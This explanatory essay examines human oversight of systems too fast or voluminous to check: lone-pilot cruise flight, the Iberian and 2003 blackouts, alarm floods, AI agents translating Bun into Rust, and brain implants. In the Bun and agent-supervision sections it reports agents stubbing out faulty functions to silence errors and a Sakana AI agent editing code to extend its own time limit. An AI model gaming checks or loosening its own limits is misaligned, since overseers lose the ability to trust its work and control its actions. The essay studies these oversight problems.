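In an airliner, two people supervise one machine. Some manufacturers want to let one pilot stay alone in the cockpit during the cruise phase of long flights while the other sleeps. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assesses this idea for the European regulator EASA. The project included a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one on fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the other on emergencies and system failures. In the experiments, one pilot was to be alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time the other needed to wake up and catch up.

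Pilots already fly alone for short periods while the other pilot rests. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes and then allows 20 minutes for recovery before that pilot takes control.

The manufacturers argue that today's automation makes longer periods with one pilot at the controls feasible. Under their proposal, the autopilot would stay on, and new systems would reduce the lone pilot's workload and detect if the pilot became incapacitated. Staff on the ground could help. If something complicated happened, the lone pilot would wake the other. Airlines could then operate some long flights with fewer pilots, and supporters say crews would have more chances to rest.

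The cruise phase of a flight is a sensible time to try leaving one pilot alone, because it is usually quiet. In the experiment on fatigue, lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower. But they were also bored, and 80% of the crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Leaving one person alone with a reliable machine recreates the vigilance problem, and no colleague is there to notice it.

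### What the second pilot contributes

A second pilot catches mistakes. In the experiment on emergencies, a lone pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed it together. Rutten and colleagues thought software could check some predictable tasks but found no replacement for a colleague's check on such a decision.

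A second pilot also notices when the first is unwell. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect it, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten et al. would require a machine to detect incapacitation about as well, and they found none that could. Cameras can measure how long a pilot's eyes stay closed, but sunglasses and poor light may defeat them. Software that looks for odd control inputs has little data during cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods. A flight attendant who checks every 15 minutes could miss the problem for most of that time, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

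*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives US accident data from the 1980s. Charter flights and similar services had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation, with 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and in each the other pilot landed safely. This is strong evidence for having another pilot aboard, but weaker evidence against the manufacturers' plan, which keeps a second pilot aboard but asleep.

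Lesser impairment seems to be much more common. Pilots in the project's survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, a rate that would affect about one 150-minute period in 200. This suggests how often a lone pilot might be below their best with nobody there to notice, but not how often an emergency would follow, because the survey did not define the problem precisely and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness.

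### Waking the other pilot

People are groggy and think less clearly for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Earlier studies suggest that it can last up to 35 minutes. Rutten and colleagues therefore advise against letting a newly woken pilot take control or join in decisions straight away. They also doubt that crews would obey a fixed waiting period in an emergency, especially if the captain had been the one asleep.

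Their own experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on performance. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had woken less than three minutes earlier. But few crews took part, and the pilot who had been asleep was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews did say they found it hard to work as a team again after the interruption.

Thirty-five minutes is therefore a cautious upper estimate, and many pilots may be useful sooner. Some emergencies would not allow even a few minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. A second pilot does not guarantee safety, since Air France 447 crashed within minutes even with two pilots at the controls, but one who was still waking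 up would have been even less help.

The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for the planned 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits. If the lone pilot could not wait, the other pilot would have to take over while still half asleep.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equal level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", though they did not show that the plan would cause more accidents. They could not judge how well several of the proposed systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details. Because the manufacturers are asking to remove an existing safeguard, it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence. The savings are uncertain too, as Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

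In August 2025, the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) presented a paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, to the UN's civil aviation agency. They objected to a plan to leave one pilot at the controls while the other rests, arguing that it was meant to cut costs and did not solve any safety problem. The federations have jobs to protect, but one of their points also bears on the loss of skill. New pilots learn much of the job by working beside experienced ones for a whole flight, and they would learn less from a colleague who was asleep for part of it.

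## Systems that act too fast or in too much detail for people to check

Some automated systems can't wait for a human decision the way a robotaxi stuck at a dark junction can. A power grid, for example, can collapse within seconds, before a person can respond. Other systems produce more than people can check, as when AI programs write a million lines of code in under two weeks. Extra staff or a later deadline can help people check more work, but neither helps an operator who has only three seconds to respond.

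### What relays do and what control rooms do

A tree touching a power line can cause a short circuit, which may raise the current to many times its normal level. Heating grows with the square of the current, so ten times the current heats the wire a hundred times as fast. A slow response can also throw nearby generators out of step with the rest of the grid. Engineers therefore leave the response to protection relays, devices that open a circuit breaker when a measurement crosses a preset limit. On high-voltage lines, this typically takes about a tenth of a second.

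A relay on a power grid can clear a fault before the control room's screens show that there was one. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on a 2003 power failure, describes control-room systems that collected readings from substations at intervals ranging from a few seconds to several minutes.

Operators prepare the grid for failures and restore it afterwards. They try to keep it able to lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest, which engineers call N-1 security. Software simulates each possible loss, and if one would cause problems, operators can bring in another power station or change the power flows. People also decide long in advance what reading should trigger each relay.

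### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on April 28, 2025. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment connected to them. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that operators have to balance reactive power locally because it cannot travel far.

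Operators had several chances to act before the last minute. According to Argus Media, a thermal power plant due to help control the voltage became unavailable the evening before, and Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, decided not to replace it. Power and voltage swung for several minutes from 12:03 and again from 12:19. Operators stopped the swings by reconnecting ten lines and cutting exports to France, but these steps also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

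Red Eléctrica asked for more thermal plants during that half hour, but the quickest needed about 90 minutes to warm up and began only minutes before the collapse, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts (MW) over 48 seconds |
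| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several regions disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens |

The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected pushed the voltage higher and set off more relays. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18. An operator who noticed the Granada trip immediately would have had 21 seconds to respond before then.

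Spain had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could absorb more reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds automatically could have limited the voltage in that time.

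Operators in the control room also couldn't see the danger clearly. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400-kilovolt grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435, so even someone watching it closely would have seen a permitted value. Albustami and Taha point out that relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on a local network, which can differ from the voltage operators see. According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

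Automatic equipment also failed, because people had set it up for other conditions. Some relays disconnected plants at voltages that should not have triggered a disconnection. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation falls short, worked as designed but raised the voltage further. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

Engineers and regulators had made these choices long before the blackout, with plenty of time to think. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* blames a failure to manage conditions that "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". That seems fair, since Portugal already required many renewable plants to help control voltage and Spain did not. The panel wants grid operators to automate their shunt reactors, as France has done for about half of its own.

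### The North American blackout of 2003

Operators had far more time before the blackout of August 14, 2003, which left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, the alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14, and nobody in the control room knew. At 14:32 a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it. The main server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. The computers paged an engineer in the IT department, whose staff worked on the fault while the operators remained unaware that anything was wrong.

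At 15:05 a high-voltage line failed. The grid was no longer N-1 secure, meaning it might not survive another single failure. The operators needed to act, but they did not know the line had failed. Relying on outdated readings, they dismissed other people's warnings. According to IT World Canada, the alarm problem came to light only at 15:42, when the control centre's lights flickered. The cascade of failures began at about 16:06, an hour after the first line failed.

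FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to warn operators that the main alarm had failed. One would have helped, and Bainbridge had discussed such "alarms on alarms" 20 years earlier. The rest of the system was still collecting valid data, so if operators had known about the fault, they could have searched the screens by hand, though slowly.

The organisation that coordinated the regional grid might have warned FirstEnergy, but its analysis software was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off the software's automatic trigger to fix a problem and had gone to lunch without remembering to switch it back on.

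FirstEnergy's alarms still worked when it lost a large generator at 13:31, but it did not check whether the grid could survive another loss, a check the utility did not routinely run. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability council, therefore blames decisions by people and organisations rather than the failed software. The US energy secretary called the blackout "largely preventable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, a description that would not fit the last 21 seconds in Spain.

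### Alarm floods

Too many alarms can leave operators almost as badly informed as having no alarms. On July 24, 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, tried to open a valve, which stayed shut although the control system showed it as open. When they realised something was wrong, they tried to send the excess liquid to the flare, which burns off waste. The flare system was overloaded and a corroded pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which exploded. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports 26 injuries and about £48 million in rebuilding costs.

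In the 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Specialists call this an alarm flood. HSE, the British safety regulator, says in its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The displays also lacked an overview of the process, which might have shown where the liquid was collecting. HSE also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so the alarms were only part of the problem.

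IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, drew lessons that include limiting alarms to a number the operator can monitor and writing down the right response to each. Later industry guidance, EEMUA 191 (first published in 1999), treats one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running, and up to ten in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. Under later standards, designers should also justify each alarm, so that messages that require no action do not become alarms.

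These limits give operators less to read because engineers have decided in advance what operators can ignore. That works in a refinery, where engineers can list most of the likely faults. It is harder with software that an AI has just written, because a serious mistake could be on any line.

### A million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. An AI agent is a program that turns a person's goal into a plan and carries it out with software tools. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude worked at once and finished in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project's success.

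The original program had 535,496 lines, so the agents translated nearly 49,000 lines a day. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. If Sumner had read the new code for eight hours a day throughout the project, he would have had less than a third of a second per line.

At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read every line. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have taken about a year to do the translation by hand. The review would therefore use up about a third of the labour that the agents saved.

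Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but spent much of the time watching how the agents worked. When the agents repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting each line. Bainbridge thought people could not check a computer by redoing its work in real time, and Sumner did not try to check the agents that way.

### What replaces reading

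Tests did most of the checking. Bun's existing test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in a language that the translation did not affect. Sumner merged the new code only when it passed on all six types of computer system, and he confirmed that the tests were running. But tests find faults only in situations that somebody thought to test. The translation passed them all and still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

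In one case, an instruction worked in the version developers use for testing but was missing from the version released to users. In another, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. A comment called the number a stand-in, and someone reading that line might well have noticed the comment.

Other agents also reviewed the code, which is a form of augmentation. At least two reviewers examined each change without seeing the writer's reasoning, and were told to look for faults. They caught serious errors, including one that would have freed the same piece of memory twice. But the reviewers were also copies of Claude, so they may have shared some of the writer's blind spots. At one stage, agents were removing error messages by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and Sumner had to tell the reviewers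 to reject such workarounds.

A computer-checked proof can cover every possible input, which tests cannot. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, provides a limited guarantee of this kind. In ordinary Rust, it rejects code that would use memory after releasing it. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of these protections. Even a complete proof covers only the property someone chose to prove, so a program can be free of memory errors and still give the wrong answer. The instruction that disappeared from Bun was valid Rust, so the compiler did not reject it.

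People can also read a random sample, which is a good way to find common faults. If 5% of functions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. Rare faults are likely to be missed. If ten dangerous mistakes were scattered at random through Bun's million lines, reading 1% of the code would take about 20 hours at the same pace and have less than a 10% chance of reaching any of them. Reviewers can improve those odds by concentrating on the riskiest code, if they know where it is.

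Together these methods seem to have worked for Bun. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one, and Anthropic began using it in its own coding tool in June with little disruption. But Bun was unusually easy to check, because the agents had a working program to copy and a large set of independent tests. A team building something new has no original to compare it with, and if agents write the tests as well, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests.

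### How people supervise agents

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or delete a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that constant requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop checking closely what they approve. They also cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People are tempted to take these shortcuts, which resemble automation bias, because agents produce plans, logs and code faster than anyone can review them.

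How often people approve requests is a poor measure of how carefully they check. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor will approve 99.9% of all requests, and someone who clicks "yes" every time will approve 100%. An employer could tell the two apart by planting harmless requests that look dangerous, as is done in security screening.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studies a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The team sets the tasks, lets the agents work without continuous supervision, and examines the results and logs afterwards. Some work that looked complete relied on a shortcut or on misaligned data. Such auditing can be thorough, because experts choose when to do it and how long to spend, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment or deleted the only copy of a file.

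For actions like these, people have to set limits before the agent starts. They can restrict which files it may change, cap what it may spend, and decide what should make it stop. People then don't need to react quickly or read everything, but the agent must not be able to remove the limits. Passi and Singh describe a research agent from Sakana AI that was supposed to stop experiments that ran too long. When experiments reached the limit, it tried to edit the code to give itself more time.

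Sumner also found that written instructions were not always enough to contain Bun's tests, some of which could use up a computer's resources. The operating system therefore capped the memory and processing power available to the tests, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Critics doubt that setting limits and checking results amounts to real control. Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when a person has a pause button or an approval prompt but cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. They recognise that reviewing every action would remove much of the reason for using an agent, so they want builders to make results easier to trace to the steps that produced them, and employers to give supervisors enough time, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues would add pauses for thought and rotate people before they tire.

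The criticism applies well to an office worker who approves commands without understanding them, but less well to Sumner, who knew the program, chose the checks, could stop the agents at any time and held back the official release after merging the code. Wilson and colleagues criticise the phrase "human in the loop", which would cover both people.

People who supervise by setting limits also have to keep checking those limits. Some of the Spanish relays that disconnected power plants too early were operating exactly as they had been set to.

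## Whether augmentation can close the gap

If machines have become too fast for people to oversee, one answer is to make people faster. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, argued for this in a Chinese television interview in September 2026, according to the business-news item *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (每经网, 2026). He said that people communicate at no more than about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) For an AI that fast, he said, talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree, however friendly the AI was. He expects anything that speeds up human communication to improve alignment between people and machines.

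OpenAI gave a milder version of the argument in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which presents brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to work with AI. Merge Labs raised $252 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. Musk and Altman both stand to gain if investors accept the argument.

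Doctors have so far tested these implants mainly on people who are paralysed or cannot speak. Giving such a patient a voice doesn't show that an implant could raise a healthy operator above the normal level. Companies often pursue both treatment and enhancement. Paradromics, for example, describes its implant as a way to "restore and enhance human capabilities". Musk conceded that today's devices are far from the fast link he has in mind, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

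Implants are only one kind of augmentation, and operators have limits other than a slow connection. An operator may get tired, stop paying attention, or not understand what the machine is doing.

### Stimulants for tired operators

Modafinil, a medicine for narcolepsy, keeps people awake by altering the levels of several chemical messengers in the brain. Dextroamphetamine is an older stimulant that the US military has given to pilots on long missions.

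John Caldwell and colleagues tested ten US Air Force pilots in a flight simulator during 37 hours without sleep. The pilots' accuracy stayed within about 27% of its rested level when they took three 100-milligram doses of modafinil, but worsened by more than 82% without the drug. Caldwell's team had earlier found that dextroamphetamine helped helicopter pilots who were kept awake for about 40 hours.

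*Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022) tested conditions closer to an ordinary night shift. Thirty-two volunteers from the Dutch air force, awake for a median of 17 hours, took 200 milligrams of modafinil, 300 milligrams of caffeine and a placebo, each on a separate day. Both drugs kept them more vigilant than the placebo did.

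All these trials measured how much loss the drug prevented. *Fatigue in Aviation*, a research review, reports that modafinil may do little for people who have slept normally. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials in healthy, rested adults and found that modafinil improved mental performance by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, while dextroamphetamine had no measurable effect. That gain would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, which is too little to help them keep up with a machine that works thousands of times faster.

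Modafinil also takes two to four hours to reach its highest level in the blood, and another 12 to 15 hours to fall by half. A pilot who takes it at midnight will still have about half the peak level the next afternoon, when they may need to sleep. Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025) report in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* that some people consistently benefit more than others. An air force may accept these drawbacks when it can't land a crew for 30 hours, but control room managers can usually change the shifts instead.

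### Brain stimulation for attention

Researchers have tried to prevent the vigilance decrement with transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS). A device passes a current of 1 to 2 milliamps through electrodes on the scalp, which makes nerve cells under one of them slightly more likely to fire. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* describes an early success by Nelson and colleagues, who applied 1 milliamp over the front of the brain for ten minutes and reported better vigilance in a simulated air traffic control task.

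Later results are mixed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites many studies that found no effect on vigilance from stimulating different parts of the brain, and several that found a benefit. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled experiments on healthy people and found no reliable effect of a single session on any mental ability they examined, though critics objected to how they combined the studies.

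One study of stroke patients, *Targeted non-invasive brain stimulation boosts attention and modulates contralesional brain networks*, found that stimulation improved attention but left the vigilance decrement unchanged. If healthy operators responded the same way, their attention would be better at the start of a watch but would still decline during it.

The timing of the current may explain some of the disagreement. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Modulatory Effect of tDCS Onset Timing in Alleviating Vigilance Decrement*, looked for a brain-wave signal that would show when to switch it on. The idea is reasonable, but researchers who can vary the timing, the electrodes and the measure of success are also more likely to find a benefit by luck. Even if the current did nothing, ten independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at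 the usual 5% threshold. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a half-hour break, so employers already have a cheaper remedy with better evidence.

### Sensors that read the operator

Sensors on the body could detect when an operator is drowsy or overloaded, though they can't make the operator more alert. The automated system could respond by sounding an alarm or taking over some tasks, as in adaptive automation.

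Detecting closed eyes is the easier problem. In 2017 Michael Fitzharris and colleagues reported on commercial trucks with cameras that monitored drivers for signs of fatigue. Fatigue events fell by about two-thirds when the system warned drivers, and by about 95% when it also informed their employer. One of the researchers worked for the company that made the cameras. The study counted only events the cameras detected, so it provides little information about those they missed.

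It is much harder to detect whether an alert person understands the situation. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) had 31 people work in an aircraft simulation for 24 minutes while sensors recorded their brain and heart activity, eye movements, breathing and sweat. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley, who defined situation awareness.) The simulation stopped 12 times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening and what would happen next. The researchers then tried to predict the scores from the sensor data.

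They measured success with *Q*², the share of the variation in scores that a model predicts in data it was not built on. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| What the sensors had to predict | *Q*² |
|---|---|
| Perceiving what is happening | 0.14 |
| Understanding it | 0.00 |
| Foreseeing what comes next | 0.26 |
| Situation awareness overall | 0.36 |

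An overall *Q*² of 0.36 means that the typical error was only 20% smaller than the error from guessing the average. The sensors therefore picked up a real signal, but it was too weak to decide when a machine should take control from a person. They failed completely to predict understanding, which the crew of Air France 447 lacked. The results also came from a laboratory, where participants wore an electrode cap and eye-tracking glasses, and could well be worse on a night shift.

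Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms, because operators are alert most of the time. Suppose an operator is drowsy 1% of the time, and a detector flags 90% of drowsy minutes and 5% of alert ones. Over 10,000 minutes, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15% of its alarms will be right.

### How fast implants are

A brain implant records signals from nerve cells through tiny electrodes, and software learns which signals go with which intended movements or sounds. The implant helps with output, when a person knows what to say or do but cannot say or do it quickly, or at all.

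The medical results are impressive. Casey Harrell, who has severe paralysis from the nerve disease ALS, speaks through an implant from the University of California, Davis, in a synthetic version of his own voice. He used it at home every day for two years without researchers present, and he works full time (Cassella, 2026, *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*; Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had chosen her own words in real time and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

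Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, moves a cursor by thought, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. In 2024 Neuralink reported that he had reached 8 bits per second in a game of clicking squares, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse.

The table converts other speeds to bits by assuming five characters per word and one bit per character. The conversion does not account for errors, which were frequent in some of the speech experiments.

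| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting through an implant (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Speech through Harrell's implant | About 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Speech through a Stanford implant (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Speech through a San Francisco implant (2023) | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| Cursor control by Arbaugh (2024) | | 8 |
| Typing by an expert | 120 words a minute | 10 |
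| Speaking at a pace suited to a presentation | 160 words a minute | 13 |

None of these implants was as fast as an expert typist, so for now a healthy operator with an implant would do better to keep using a keyboard.

### Whether thought or output is the bottleneck

Implants will get faster, but that will help only if people have more information to send. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) doubt that they do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second.

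They estimate how many different actions a person could choose from in a given time. An expert typist hits ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to choosing among roughly 1,000 possible strings of letters every second.

Slow fingers might explain the typist's limit, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one takes 65 bits. A record holder did it in about 5.5 seconds:

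65 bits / 5.5 seconds = 11.8 bits per second

The rate was about the same as for typing, even though the hands did little during those seconds. Memorising a shuffled deck of cards gave 18 bits per second. If thought is this slow, a faster output channel would have nothing extra to carry. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone could handle. They call the feeling of having far more to express "the Musk illusion".

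The figure is rough. Their table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech at 39, but their calculation for a spoken presentation gives 13. The difference comes largely from how researchers count the information in language. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated that the mental processes for selecting and prioritising information handle only 3 to 4 bits per second.

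Some neuroscientists object that the limit applies only to deliberate thought. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a published comment by Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei nevertheless called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The objection matters for a pilot flying by hand but less for oversight, because judging whether a machine is doing the right thing is deliberate work.

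Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* offers a number for movement. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and someone records them ten times a second, describing the body's posture takes

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation overstates what a person controls because it treats every joint as independent and every position as equally likely. When someone walks, their joints move together in a pattern that hardly changes from one step to the next.

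Matt Angle of Paradromics makes a better case in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He accepts that people make decisions at 10 to 50 bits per second, but argues that an implant must record far more than that to work out what they decided. He compares the implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. He also thinks people with paralysis want the experience of moving and seeing, as well as the result. Both points justify fast implants for patients, but neither is a reason to expect that a healthy overseer would think faster with one.

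Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas that never reaches the hands or mouth. Researchers could test this by giving someone an implant that is no longer the slowest part of the system and seeing whether they exceed the usual limit. Nobody in the table has come close enough to typing speed for that test.

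Jiang also expects confirmation to become a bottleneck. An implant that reads more of the brain will pick up more of the words users prepare but never say and the movements they prepare but cancel, and users have to confirm which of these to send. Without this step, software in a car or control room could act on an operator's passing thought about braking. Jiang is also sceptical about writing a skill directly into the brain, because one pianist's pattern of brain activity would not suit another's hands. The same is presumably true of a pilot's feel for the controls.

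Musk is right that even a modest increase in speed would be an improvement. But the gap he describes is so wide that the dispute over the exact human rate hardly affects it. A person who communicated at 3,900 bits per second, 100 times as fast as ordinary speech, would still be about 250 million times slower than a machine exchanging a trillion bits per second.

Few of the oversight failures in cars, aircraft and power grids happened because people could not send commands fast enough. Choosing between braking, steering left and steering right takes less than two bits. At 10 bits per second, an operator in Spain could have sent 210 bits in the 21 seconds before the point of no return, which is enough to identify a switch and order it closed. But the operator could not have known in time which switch to choose. An implant could save a driver the second or so it takes to put down a phone and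 reach the wheel, but the driver would still have to understand what was happening on the road.

The same limit applies to checking an AI's work. If Bun's million new lines averaged 40 characters, with one bit of information per character, they would hold 40 million bits. A person who took in 10 bits per second would need about 1,100 hours to read them. That is roughly half the 2,000 hours needed for careful review, so reviewers may already be working fairly close to as fast as people can think.

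In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, says neural engineering may never overcome this speed limit. Zheng and Meister expect people to give up some jobs instead. They suggest that once roads are rebuilt for machines that think faster than people, people will be too slow to use them and should stay off.

### Machine assistants

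If people can't take in more information, a second machine could pass on only what matters. Whether this helps depends on what it is compared with.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. People did considerably better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. AI assistance can therefore improve a person's work without bringing it up to the level of AI working alone.

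In two experiments, people working with an AI did better than either alone only when the people were better than the AI to begin with. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) cites an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People with the AI were right 69% of the time, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. In a test on identifying birds, people were better than the AI (81% against 73%), and the combination reached 90%. People seem to know when to trust a machine only if they are good at the task themselves. That is discouraging for oversight, since people most want help with tasks that the machine now does better than they do.

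The gain on creative tasks is less certain than the loss on decisions. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and their average gain was not statistically significant. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so nearly all used AI systems much weaker than today's.

A trial published later in 2024 had a similar result. Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose difficult cases and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90%.

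A Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women got a better result by dividing the work differently between software and radiologists. The software read every mammogram first, then sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, instead of the usual two for every image. Radiologists working this way found 29% more cancers than radiologists working alone, with 44% less reading, and recalled about as many healthy women. The trial didn't test the software alone, so it can't show whether the software would have done even better without radiologists.

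### Who checks the second machine

An overseer who relies on an assistant has two machines to check. If the overseer can't judge the first machine's work unaided, they may not be able to judge the assistant's assessment of it either. A third machine could check the assistant, but someone would have to check that machine too.

How much each extra checker helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the others. In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 1,000 errors and each checker misses 10% of the errors it can recognise. The table shows how many errors get past every checker if all the checkers share some of the AI's blind spots.

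| Errors in the shared blind spot | One checker | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 190 | 109 | 101 |
| 50% | 550 | 505 | 501 |

Each added checker removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors if the checkers are independent. But when they share a blind spot that covers half the errors, the second and third add almost nothing, and the overseer may feel safer because three machines agree.

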